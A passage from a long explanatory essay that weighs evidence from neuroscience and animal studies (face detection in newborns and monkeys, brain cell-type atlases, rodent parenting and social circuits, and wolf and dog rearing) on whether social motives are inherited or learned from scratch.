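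To decide between these possibilities, Tooby and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest plausible list of inherited values and adding to it only when no known learning process could derive the behaviour from what is already there. Walking needs no motive of its own, since it takes an animal to other things it wants, but eating and sex need separate motives. With the compassion / spite circuit, Byrnes tries to derive concern for friends from a few crude signals, which can be read as an attempt to keep the list short. Tooby and colleagues say that psychologists have made little progress on the list in a century, and that the minimum usually turns out to be surprisingly large when someone works it out.

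### What learning from scratch rules out

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes gives a more exact statement of the opposing hypothesis, that the cortex learns from scratch. He thinks that until the cortex has learned something, its outputs help the animal no more often than they would by chance. He says the same of the striatum and the cerebellum.

The hypothesis allows the genome to set the layout and learning rules of the cortex, how fast each area learns, and the ages at which it learns most readily. Byrnes says even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would be compatible with the hypothesis, though he doubts there are so many. The hypothesis also does not imply that behaviour comes from the environment. If a songbird inherited its standard for good song instead of memorising an older bird's song, it would still have to learn to sing by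 trial and error, but most people would call its song innate.

So some opponents of the hypothesis disagree with it less than they seem to. The specialised learning mechanisms that Carruthers defends need not conflict with it, since a special learning rule for faces would be consistent with both his view and Byrnes's. Tooby and colleagues call a trait innate if it develops reliably in the species' normal surroundings, even if it needs experience to do so. A cortical area that always came to recognise faces, because every infant sees faces, could therefore be innate in their sense and also learned from scratch in Byrnes's.

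The disagreement is about whether any part of the cortex responds usefully to faces, relatives or cheats before it has learned anything. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Elman, Bates and colleagues took Byrnes's side, arguing that probably no higher-level knowledge is innate. They meant that genes do not fix the detailed connections that would store such knowledge, and they denied that this made them radical empiricists.

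The two views differ on what someone would need to reproduce to copy human learning. If Byrnes is right, they would need the reward circuits, the brainstem's detectors, and the cortex's layout and timetable. If the cortex is pretrained, they would also need the starting strengths of at least some connections. Further learning might overwrite these strengths, as it overwrites the inborn estimates in the simple update rule, but by then they could have influenced what the learner noticed and which concepts it formed.

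### Evidence from the structure of the cortex

Byrnes argues partly from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every area of the cortex runs a more or less similar algorithm. If one algorithm handles vision, language, movement and planning in adults, the differences between areas must come largely from what each has learned. Artificial networks called transformers show that this is possible, because the same basic design can learn to produce text, images or robot commands. Byrnes adds that six-layered cortex shades gradually into the simpler three-layered kind, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms.

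The uniformity of the cortex is itself disputed, and differences in cell types between areas count against a strict version of it. Both sides can cite experiments in which researchers rerouted signals from a ferret's eyes to its auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex learned to process the signals, which suggests that it learns flexibly. But according to Metapsychology's review of *The Blank Slate*, Pinker stresses that the resulting visual maps were fuzzier and less organised than normal ones. Someone who thinks the cortex learns from scratch can attribute this to wiring and settings that suit sound better than sight.

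Another argument comes from pattern separation, in which a layer of small neurons mixes incoming signals in many different combinations so that later neurons can learn from the useful ones. Byrnes thinks the mixing is random at a small scale. If so, the meaning of each output isn't fixed in advance, and evolution could not have pretrained the neurons that receive it. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of these mixing cells, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information (8 billion bits). Even if the whole genome were devoted to wiring these cells, it would provide less than 0.16 bits per cell, and specifying one of two possible inputs takes one bit.

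This shows only that the genome can't list the connections one by one. A short rule can generate a lot of wiring. Some artificial networks can perform nearly as well without training as the trained network does, using connection strengths generated from a description several orders of magnitude smaller than the full set. Better evidence for randomness comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which differ in how the equivalent cells connect. Byrnes is unsure whether the same holds in vertebrates. Many, but not all, areas of the human cortex contain mixing cells.

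He is confident mostly because, after years of assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, he keeps finding what he regards as elegant explanations of other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable basis for continuing to work with the hypothesis, but it is weaker as evidence for anyone else, since he both devises and judges the explanations.

### Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks

If the cortex is useless at birth, any useful behaviour in a newborn must come from another part of the brain or from learning in the womb. This is hard to test. Babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music as well as at adults who stick out theirs, so the newborn imitation reported in widely respected books may not be imitation. By three months, Byrnes notes, an infant has also had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

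The evidence that newborns turn towards faces is better. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a test of 24 babies with a mean age of 37 minutes. An experimenter slowly moved a white, head-shaped board in an arc around each baby, without knowing which of three patterns was on the front. The babies' eyes followed a simple drawing of a face for 48 degrees on average, a drawing with the features scrambled for 40 degrees and a blank outline for 21 degrees. A second group of 41 newborns also followed the face further than an upside-down or scrambled pattern. They followed three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth nearly as far as the face.

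Newborns' preference for faces seems to depend on how the features are arranged, not just on their large size and high contrast. In one experiment, newborns looked at a face 69% of the time when it was compared with a pattern that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail in a different arrangement. Rapid learning is an unlikely explanation, because in the first hours after birth older babies did not show a stronger preference than younger ones. But the preference is crude, since a checkerboard designed to be as visible as possible attracted newborns much more than the face did.

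The preference changes with age. Five-week-olds still turned further to follow a face, but ten-week-olds did not. When the babies looked at still pictures, only the ten-week-olds preferred the face. To explain this change, Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. Conspec, which is present at birth and lies below the cortex, turns the baby towards anything roughly face-like. Conlern, which depends on the cortex, learns about faces because the baby keeps looking at them, and takes over at about two months.

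Johnson, Senju and Tomalski recount that this theory was inspired by research on chicks, which allowed experiments that nobody could do on babies. Chicks reared in the dark prefer to approach a stuffed hen over less natural objects. The head and neck must be arranged correctly, but those of another species of similar size work just as well. Like goslings, chicks also imprint on conspicuous objects. When researchers destroyed a particular region on both sides of the forebrain, the chicks lost this learned preference but kept the inborn attraction to hens. This is strong evidence that, in chicks, the inherited information and the learning are in different parts of the brain.

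These results count against a completely blank brain, but they fit Byrnes's division well. A believer in modularity can reply that an inherited template for faces is an innate idea wherever it is. That is fair, though an engineer could copy the template along with the brainstem. The human template may also be partly in the cortex. Morton and Johnson did not rule out a contribution from its deeper layers, and they cite evidence that one-day-old babies can detect the orientation of bars, an ability usually attributed to the cortex.

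The most likely site for a face detector below the cortex is the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. In 2024, Gongchen Yu and colleagues reported that neurons there in adult monkeys respond more strongly to faces than to other objects within about 40 milliseconds, before the cortex's specialised face areas become active. That speed seems to favour an inherited detector. But the responses almost disappeared when the researchers silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the cortex, so in adults the fast signal depends on early visual cortex. A newborn might still use the direct path from the eye to the midbrain, which matures sooner. If recordings from newborn monkeys showed that their face detection also needed the cortex, Byrnes would have to attribute that detection to learning before birth or accept an exception to his hypothesis.

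### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

Adult monkeys and humans have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. These patches lie in similar places across members of a species, which makes them an obvious candidate for inherited social knowledge. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) tested whether the patches need experience to develop by rearing three macaques from birth without letting them see a face. The New Statesman reported that the carers wore welder's masks. The monkeys could hear and smell other macaques.

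After a year, brain scans showed no face patches in the monkeys. They had normal areas for hands, bodies and scenes, all of which they had seen, and when they viewed pictures they looked mostly at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys look at faces. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, add that later exposure to faces never produced areas as strong as those of normally reared monkeys. They also describe young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart, which evolution can't have prepared them to do, and developed areas for the symbols in consistent places.

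Arcaro and Livingstone conclude that the cortex inherits maps of the visual field. The parts that handle the centre of the field are biased from the start towards small, curved shapes, and face areas later form there. Byrnes can count the maps as inherited layout. The bias towards curves is closer to inherited knowledge, since it is a preference for a kind of content, but it is much simpler than a concept of a person.

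An earlier result from Yoichi Sugita (2008) seems to conflict with this one. He reared Japanese macaques for at least six months without letting them see faces, and they still preferred pictures of human and monkey faces to pictures of other objects. They then became attuned to the faces of whichever species they were allowed to see. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) took findings like this to challenge the traditional view that face recognition depends mainly on experience. The review *Face processing in animal models* similarly concludes that there is an early, rough representation of faces, and cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques that had not seen faces either.

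A detector below the cortex could reconcile much of this, because it would make a monkey look at faces even without face patches and would supply the examples from which the patches normally form. It does not explain why Sugita's monkeys preferred faces and Arcaro's preferred hands. The studies used different species and tests, which may account for the difference, or hands may have become unusually interesting to monkeys who saw no companions except masked people. Arcaro's study had three animals, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

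The best reply in support of inherited social knowledge comes from evidence on people blind from birth. Some of their temporal-lobe areas still distinguish categories, including faces, through other senses, so visual experience can't have determined where those areas are. One explanation is that the cortex inherits a rough category for faces. Another, which Byrnes's hypothesis permits, is that it inherits long-range connections that make certain areas well placed to learn about people through any sense.

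None of these experiments measured whether the animals cared about each other. But the face-deprived monkeys integrated normally when Arcaro and Livingstone's group moved them in with other juveniles. So monkeys probably don't get their social motives from inherited face patches, although voices, smells and touch could have engaged other inherited circuits.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex in early childhood

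More direct evidence about morality comes from people who suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when they were very young. Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (1999) studied two such people as adults. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings and had broadly normal intelligence. Yet they lied and stole, had no lasting friendships and showed little guilt, and punishment did not change their behaviour.

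People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave badly, but they can usually still say what is right and why. Anderson's patients had trouble doing this and reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. In a larger group, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that patients whose damage dated from childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, whereas patients injured as adults rejected such acts as often as healthy people did.

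The contrast with adult patients fits learning from scratch at least as well as it fits the idea, which a believer in modularity might propose, that the injury destroyed inherited machinery for moral thought. If the damaged area is where people learn to connect actions with how they and others will feel, an early injury would prevent the learning, while a late one would leave some of its results stored elsewhere. The fact that no other area took over is some evidence for modularity, since infants sometimes recover completely from brain damage, and in a uniform cortex a neighbouring area might be expected to learn the same job. But neighbouring areas might be unable to take over because they lack the inherited connections to the amygdala and hypothalamus.

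The cases therefore can't settle whether the prefrontal cortex starts with any moral content, but they do count against the idea that inherited rewards and an ordinary upbringing are enough to copy human values. As far as anyone knows, the injuries spared the hypothalamus and brainstem, so these people had most of the inherited reward circuits and an ordinary upbringing, and still did not develop normal concern for others. A copy would also need the right connections between the rewards and the system that learns from them.

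## How specific the circuits for social motives are

Byrnes's theory requires the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain many special-purpose circuits, including some for social life, whereas shard theory and Heyes's account need only a few crude ones. Biologists can look for such circuits by counting the kinds of neuron in each part of the brain, or by switching particular neurons on and off and watching what the animal does.

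### Counting the kinds of neuron

Neurons in a brain carry essentially the same genes but use different ones. To sort them, researchers separate brain tissue into single cells or cell nuclei, measure the RNA each cell makes when it uses its genes, and use a computer to group cells with similar RNA. They call each group a cluster and treat it as a candidate cell type.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts about 4 million mouse cells into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 consist of neurons. The table divides the neurons by location and effect. An excitatory neuron makes the neurons it contacts more likely to fire, and an inhibitory neuron makes them less likely to.

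| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus and related areas, excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and nearby areas, inhibitory | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and parts of the amygdala, both kinds | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and habenula, excitatory | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory, dopamine and serotonin | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 1,040 |

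Some clusters appear in two rows, because inhibitory neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble those in neighbouring parts of the forebrain. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and the structures that develop with it had an intermediate number, although they are 4 to 15 times the size of any other major part of the brain and supplied far more of the cells sampled. Heavier sampling therefore doesn't explain the higher counts in the deep areas. Yao and colleagues probably missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, where large neurons often break when the tissue is separated.

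Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, used a different method to group cell nuclei from 55 mice into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are the lower parts of the brainstem. Most of the clusters they could map to the brain were each found in three or fewer small structures.

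The human brain shows the same pattern. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) examined more than 3 million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brain. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters of these cells, divided into 3,313 subclusters. According to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neuron than the cortex. About 35% of the subclusters (1,145) belong to a group that Siletti's team named "splatter" neurons, because they look scattered when plotted. These neurons make up less than 9% of the cells in the atlas and come mostly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain.

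Scientific American reported that the tissue came from three men, plus one sample of motor cortex from a woman. These samples are enough to show a large difference between brain regions, but far too few to show how people differ or whether women's brains contain cell types that men's lack.

A later atlas covers only the human hypothalamus. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) combined new samples with Siletti's and sorted 433,369 cells into 452 clusters, 413 of them neurons. Of the neuron clusters, 131 (32%) had no counterpart in a mouse atlas. Part of the mismatch arose because the two atlases covered slightly different tissue. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both covered well, 30 of 91 human clusters had no match.

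Even the circuits for hunger differ in detail between mice and humans. Humans have a kind of appetite-suppressing neuron with receptors for both leptin, a hormone from body fat, and GLP-1, the hormone that drugs such as semaglutide imitate. In mice, these receptors are on separate groups of cells. Nearly all experiments on social circuits use rodents, and a result in mice is a reason to look for something similar in people but doesn't show that people have it.

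### Copying old types or adding new ones

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the regional pattern with Byrnes's division of the brain. They think evolution enlarges a learning area mainly by adding more cells of the same types, much as an engineer enlarges a neural network without rewriting its program. If all areas of the cortex run much the same algorithm, they can share cell types. The human lineage could then double the size of its cortex in about 6 million years without evolving many new ones.

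They argue that a steering area can't grow by adding copies of its existing circuits, because each innate behaviour has its own inputs, outputs and timing. For example, a swallowing circuit in the medulla must activate dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring the animal's breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. More copies of that circuit would not help the animal vomit or keep warm. New behaviours therefore require new circuits, which on this view are made from new cell types.

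Chen and Macosko express the difference as a pair of scaling laws of the form

T = c × Nᵇ

N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types and c is a constant. The exponent b determines how quickly types accumulate as regions get larger. It is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Chen and Macosko propose that b is below 1 for learning areas and above 1 for steering areas. The exponents in this table are invented, and each row starts from a region with 10,000 neurons and 10 types.

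| Exponent b | Types among 10,000 neurons | Among 100,000 | Among 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 158 | 2,512 |

The exponent b depends heavily on whether neighbouring structures share their cell types. Suppose regions are made up of equally large structures, so that a region with ten structures has ten times as many neurons as a region with one. If each structure has its own types, the larger region also has ten times as many types, and b is 1. If all the structures share the same types, the number of types stays constant and b is 0. An exponent above 1 would require larger regions to have more types per neuron.

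The data also come from different regions of the mouse brain, whereas the proposal is about how regions grow over evolution. A better test would compare the same region across species. The human hypothalamus is far larger than the mouse's, yet Tadross and colleagues compared 413 human neuron clusters with only 320 from mice. An exponent above 1 would predict a much greater difference. The comparison is rough, since the number of clusters depends on how many cells researchers sample and how finely they divide them, but it doesn't support the idea that a steering area gains cell types faster than it gains neurons.

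Yao and colleagues interpret the same regional pattern differently. In their atlas, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many closely related cell types, while the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer types, which differ from each other in many more genes. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Macosko's description of steering areas as collections of "highly discrete, bespoke cell types". Yao and colleagues suggest that the deep areas are ancient and have changed little because survival depends on them, and that the upper areas have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think there is continuing evolutionary pressure to add new types to the deep areas, and cite evidence that the midbrain has gained some fairly recently.

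Both accounts could be partly right, because a small difference in gene use can give two neurons different connections and so different jobs. On either account, the deep areas contain many small, localised groups of cells, as Byrnes's theory would lead us to expect. This isn't independent confirmation of the whole theory. Chen and Macosko took the idea of two subsystems from Byrnes, who also helped them with the paper, and Chen and Macosko both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues.

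### Why a cell type need not be a motive

Each of the 1,404 clusters in the hypothalamus and nearby amygdala is a group of cells with similar RNA, and its boundaries depend partly on method, so the clusters shouldn't be read as a list of drives. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reports that an early study of one family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex found three types, a later one found six, and the number went on doubling or tripling from one study to the next. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their own clusters may not be true cell types.

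Real cell types can also have functions that involve no motive. Siletti's team found 147 subclusters of splatter neurons in samples from the parabrachial nuclei, a small part of the pons that relays information about taste, breathing and body temperature. Some came from neighbouring tissue, but the number still illustrates how much variety a brain may need just to regulate the body. We can't determine from an atlas how many of the thousands of types elsewhere are involved in responding to other people.

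One motive may depend on several types of neuron, as caring for young seems to, and one type may contribute to several behaviours. In the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, neurons that produce a small protein called galanin are important for parenting in mice. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* reviews evidence that galanin neurons there also take part in sleep.

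The same marker can have a different role in another species. Yamashita, Takeuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Male-predominant galanin mediates androgen-dependent aggressive chases in medaka*, studied medaka, a small fish in which one group of preoptic galanin neurons occurs almost only in males. Males without working galanin chased each other much less. The researchers removed the protein rather than the cells, so the result isn't directly comparable with the experiments on mice. But it does show that we can't infer that an animal is a devoted parent from galanin neurons in its preoptic area.

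Animals with mostly the same cell types can also differ greatly in social behaviour. Virgin female mice usually carry a stray pup back to the nest, while virgin males often attack it. Yet Yao and colleagues found only 26 clusters, out of 5,322, in which cells from one sex greatly outnumbered those from the other, and only five that were specific to one sex.

The atlases are evidence that the genome can specify elaborate machinery in the brain, but they don't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and his critics. Pope and Turner never denied that the genome can build a swallowing circuit. To test their claim about rewards, we have to know what the cells do.

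### Neurons that make mice care for pups

Parenting is the best-studied case. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from retrieving their pups, grooming them and building nests, although the rats can still move and perceive normally. Researchers have since found comparable effects in mice, marmosets and sheep. The marmoset finding is especially relevant to humans because marmosets are primates.

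Damage of this kind destroys many types of cell at once. In 2014, Zheng Wu and colleagues singled out the galanin neurons, many of which had been active when mice cared for pups. Killing these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes. The team also activated them in virgin males using optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then activate them with light from an optical fibre. The males stopped attacking pups and groomed them. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* summarizes the work.

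These males had never fathered or raised pups, so they could not have learned from being parents. This is strong evidence for an innate circuit. The circuit is normally inactive in such males, so something must control when it becomes active. In females, pregnancy helps control this. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* reports that hormones acting on the galanin neurons are critical for the onset of parenting. A steering circuit can therefore change an animal's priorities before it has learned anything about pups.

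*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* reports that using a drug to activate a nearby group of hypothalamic neurons, upstream of the preoptic galanin neurons, made virgin females more parental. In mothers with no pups present, 48.1% of a subset of the galanin neurons were active after the drug, compared with 7.7% after an injection of salt water, with four animals in each group. The groups are small, but the difference is large, and it shows that one inherited group of cells can switch on another without the sight or smell of a pup.

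Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) traced where the galanin neurons send their signals and found separate pools with different destinations. Activating the connection to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps organise movement, made mice groom pups more. Activating the connection to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice climb over a barrier more often to reach pups but didn't change how they treated the pups. A third pool, which projects to the amygdala, affected how much the mice interacted with other adults.

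Parenting in mice is therefore at least partly modular, in that researchers can alter one component without changing the others. But the review *Parenting* points out that every brain area known to be involved in parenting, including the preoptic area, is also critical for other behaviours, some of them not social.

### Triggering a behaviour and teaching one

Byrnes's theory needs circuits that issue a reward as well as trigger social behavior. A circuit that makes a mouse groom a pup could instead work like the knee-jerk reflex, which makes the leg kick but doesn't teach anyone to seek out taps on the knee. Researchers can test for a reward by seeing whether an animal will learn something new, such as pressing a bar, to get access to a pup.

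Mother rats will learn a new action to get access to pups. Lee, Clancy and Fleming (2000) trained them to press a bar that delivered pups, and found that damage to the medial preoptic area reduced the pressing. Rats have no instinct to press bars, so the mothers must have learned the action from its result. Kohl's barrier experiment also supports this, though climbing towards a pup shows motivation at that moment but not necessarily learning.

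*Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* describes a theory in which signals from the preoptic area to the dopamine system and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, motivate animals to care for their young. In this theory, signals to the periaqueductal grey control the movements of caregiving. One small area could plausibly both trigger caregiving and make animals willing to work for access to pups, through different connections.

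Pressing a bar for pups doesn't show whether the mother values contact with them or their welfare. Wanting contact would be enough to make her press it, even if she didn't care whether the pups were well. In the wild, touching a pup and helping it usually go together, but an experimenter could separate them by offering her a choice between a pup she can touch and one she can only help.

Dayu Lin and colleagues (2011) used optogenetics to activate neurons in the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked other males, females and even inanimate objects. Silencing the area reversibly reduced fighting between males. A mouse that attacks an object presumably hasn't concluded that the object is a rival, so the stimulation seems to have triggered the attack without the mouse first identifying an enemy, as it normally would.

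That experiment alone is consistent with attack being a reflex. Annegret Falkner and colleagues (2016) therefore let male mice start trials in which they could briefly attack a weaker male. Some of the mice quickly learned the task. Their ventromedial neurons became active while they were seeking a fight, before there was anyone to attack, and this activity changed as the mice learned the task and later as they gave it up. Inactivating the area reduced the seeking, and stimulating it made the seeking faster. The area thus helps produce learned behavior aimed at getting a fight, as well as the attack itself, although the chance to fight may be rewarding because of activity elsewhere in the brain.

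The ventromedial neurons also show why a label such as "aggression cell" can mislead. Lin's recordings showed that the populations involved in fighting and mating overlap. Hyosang Lee and colleagues (2014) later found that weak stimulation of one genetically defined group made male mice mount others and stronger stimulation made them attack, so behavior can depend as much on the strength of a signal as on which cells carry it.

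### The need for company

Wanting company resembles friendship more than parenting or fighting does. Gillian Matthews and colleagues (2016) studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, part of the brainstem. After mice spent a short time alone, the connections onto these neurons had changed, and the neurons responded more strongly when the mice met another mouse. Activating the neurons made mice spend more time with others. But the mice avoided places where the researchers had activated these neurons, which suggests that the activation felt bad.

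This combination makes sense if the neurons produce something like loneliness. Hunger is unpleasant too, and it makes an animal seek food because eating relieves it. Inhibiting the neurons removed the extra sociability that mice normally show after isolation. The effects also depended on a mouse's rank in its group, and so on its social history.

Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) found two directly connected groups of neurons in the preoptic area of mice. One group was active during isolation and promoted the search for company. The other was active at reunion and signaled that the mouse had had enough company. Both groups also connect with areas involved in reward, emotion and bodily needs. Liu and colleagues describe this system as social homeostasis, by analogy with how the body regulates food and water.

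They also found that mice need touch to satisfy this drive, and that seeing, hearing or smelling a companion is not enough. Touch reaches the brain along fixed routes, which suggests how an inherited circuit could recognise company without a concept of a companion. The resulting reward might be crude, because it is a reward for another animal's presence, and an animal could have it in full without caring whether its companion was in pain.

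The most direct evidence that such circuits drive learning comes from Rongfeng Hu and colleagues (2021). They built a device in which mice could learn to perform an action for a chance to interact with another mouse, and mice of both sexes did so repeatedly. Inhibitory neurons in the medial amygdala promoted this learning through their connection to the medial preoptic area, in the hypothalamus, and activating these neurons increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. This pathway links a social encounter to a signal that can strengthen a new habit, which is close to what Byrnes's account of credit assignment requires.

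However, the chain starts in the amygdala, which Byrnes assigns mostly to the learning subsystem. He could reply that the medial amygdala receives innate signals, such as the smell of other mice, or that it contains predictors that circuits lower down have trained. Either is possible. The experiment shows that the reward exists, but not that the hypothalamus computes it alone.

### Comforting and rescuing

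Mice help each other in ways that look more like compassion. Mingmin Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that mice lick an injured companion at the site of the injury, which helps it cope with the pain. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, represented the companion's pain differently from its general stress. Mice licked more when this area was stimulated and less when it was silenced.

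Wenjian Sun and colleagues (2025) gave mice a partner that was unconscious or dead. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. These actions helped open the partner's airway and sped up its recovery, and the mice stopped when the partner began to move. They were more likely to do this for a familiar partner. The behaviour required oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, which responded differently to unconscious and active partners.

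This result does not show that the mice wanted their partners to recover. An unresponsive companion might be disturbing in itself, and rough handling might be an inherited response that tends to end when the companion wakes. Natural selection could favour this response because it saves relatives, even if no mouse represents the benefit. Here too, a learning experiment would separate the two explanations. If mice learned an unfamiliar action because it revived a partner, and stopped when it no longer worked, the partner's recovery would be acting as a reward.

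Diego Scheggia and colleagues (2022) came closer to this with food. Their mice chose between an option that fed only themselves and one that also fed a companion, much like learners A and B in the earlier example. Whether a mouse came to prefer sharing depended on its sex, hunger and rank, and on how well it knew the companion. Neurons in the basolateral amygdala that project to the prefrontal cortex contributed to the preference. The choice was arbitrary, so something about feeding the companion must have reinforced it. That could have been the companion's behaviour afterwards, a more agreeable smell or sound, or a signal of its state like the one in Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit.

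The evidence on comforting and sharing implicates the cortex and amygdala at least as much as the hypothalamus. This is consistent with Byrnes's theory, in which the cortex and amygdala both play a part in sympathy. But the crucial part of the theory remains untested, because none of these studies identifies an inherited circuit that converts another animal's apparent relief into a reward.

Byrnes's best guess in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is that the cells signalling the presence or thought of another person are in the medial preoptic area, because many groups of cells there are involved in social interaction. Liu's reunion neurons are in roughly that area. But the cells Byrnes describes would also have to respond when an animal thought about an absent companion, and Liu's mice needed to touch one.

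### Evidence from people

Researchers can't ethically breed people with light-sensitive neurons, so what they know about the effects of activating the human hypothalamus and midbrain comes mainly from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which people experienced despair, shame, extreme generosity and déjà vu as signs that these areas contain drives for complex emotions. Three of the four cases involve a single patient each.

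Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues (1999) reported a case of despair caused by electrical stimulation in a 65-year-old woman they were treating for Parkinson's disease. One contact of an electrode implanted in her brain lay in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. Within seconds of the team switching on that contact, she looked deeply sad, began to cry and said she no longer wished to live. The feeling disappeared less than 90 seconds after the current stopped. She had no history of depression, so stimulating a deep brain area had caused complete despair without any event to prompt it.

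Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2022) stimulated a spot near the ventromedial hypothalamus in one patient with electrodes in many parts of the brain. The patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. Stimulating part of the same structure in mice makes them attack. The results might differ because of the species, the neighbouring groups of cells stimulated, or the methods used, since an electric current activates every kind of cell nearby as well as fibres passing through.

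The finding about shame bears most directly on Byrnes's ideas about approval, because people normally feel shame about how they appear to others. If stimulating a few cells in the hypothalamus can produce shame, the hypothalamus might contain a dedicated circuit for it. But single pulses at the same site also evoked responses in the amygdala, hippocampus, insula and several parts of the frontal cortex. The current may have caused a general bad feeling that the patient's cortex then interpreted as shame, in line with Heyes's view that people learn to interpret vague feelings. Data from one patient aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. It would help to know whether stimulating the same site produces shame in people from different cultures, or in people who are thinking about something pleasant.

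The evidence on generosity is weaker still. Deborah Amstutz and colleagues (2021) published a case series on "reckless generosity", Parkinson's disease and dopamine. Drugs that replace or imitate dopamine are a standard treatment for the disease, and they sometimes cause compulsive gambling or shopping. A patient who gives away too much money may have the same loss of restraint, rather than care more about the people who receive it. Such cases can show that dopamine affects giving, but not that the midbrain contains a drive to be generous.

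The déjà vu case shows that a feeling evoked by an electrode may not arise where the electrode is. Clement Hamani and colleagues (2008) were stimulating the hypothalamus of a patient with severe obesity when the patient unexpectedly began to relive old memories. The current probably reached the memory system through the fornix, a bundle of fibres that serves the hippocampus and runs through that part of the hypothalamus.

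An injury that destroyed a small group of cells and with it all of a person's compassion would be powerful evidence that compassion has dedicated cells, but Chen and Macosko explain why doctors could easily miss such a case. Many cell types in the deep areas of the brain are rare. If a type had only a few thousand neurons, a 30% loss would be several hundred to a thousand or so, too few for the usual counting methods to distinguish from normal differences between people. Scientists have documented the selective loss of cells in the substantia nigra partly because those cells are dark enough to see with the naked eye. So the absence of well-known cases is only weak evidence that human compassion has no dedicated cells.

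Mice and rats have specific circuits for parenting, fighting and seeking company, and at least some of these circuits support new learning. These findings make it hard to defend the view that mammals inherit rewards only for things like food and warmth and learn all their social motives from those. People very probably inherit something comparable for parenting and company, given the results in other mammals and the fact that many hypothalamic cells are similar across species.

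The evidence for a circuit specific to compassion is limited to behaviour in rodents that could have simpler explanations. There is even less evidence for fairness and pride, because there is no agreed way to recognise either in a mouse. The findings on rodents are also consistent with shard theory. A child born with a reward for touch and company, and raised by parents with an innate drive to care for it, has more to learn from than the rewards of juice and warmth, and might learn compassion without a circuit specific to it.

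## What happens when upbringing is the same but inheritance differs

Researchers can separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing by raising genetically different animals in the same way. If the animals turn out differently, their genes must have contributed. It is harder to tell how the genes contributed, because species like squirrels and people differ in much besides their reward circuits.

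### Wolves and dogs that grew up with people

Hannah Salomons and colleagues (2021) tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had spent much more time with people, who had cared for them almost around the clock from the age of about ten days, feeding them by hand and sleeping beside them. The dogs, retrievers from an assistance-dog programme, had stayed with their mothers and littermates. If human contact were enough to make a young animal sociable towards humans, the wolves should have been friendlier than the dogs.

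Dogs were about 30 times as likely as wolves to approach a stranger. When a person indicated which of two bowls held food, 17 of 31 dogs chose correctly more often than guessing would explain, and none of 26 wolves did. The two species did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the dogs weren't simply better at tests.

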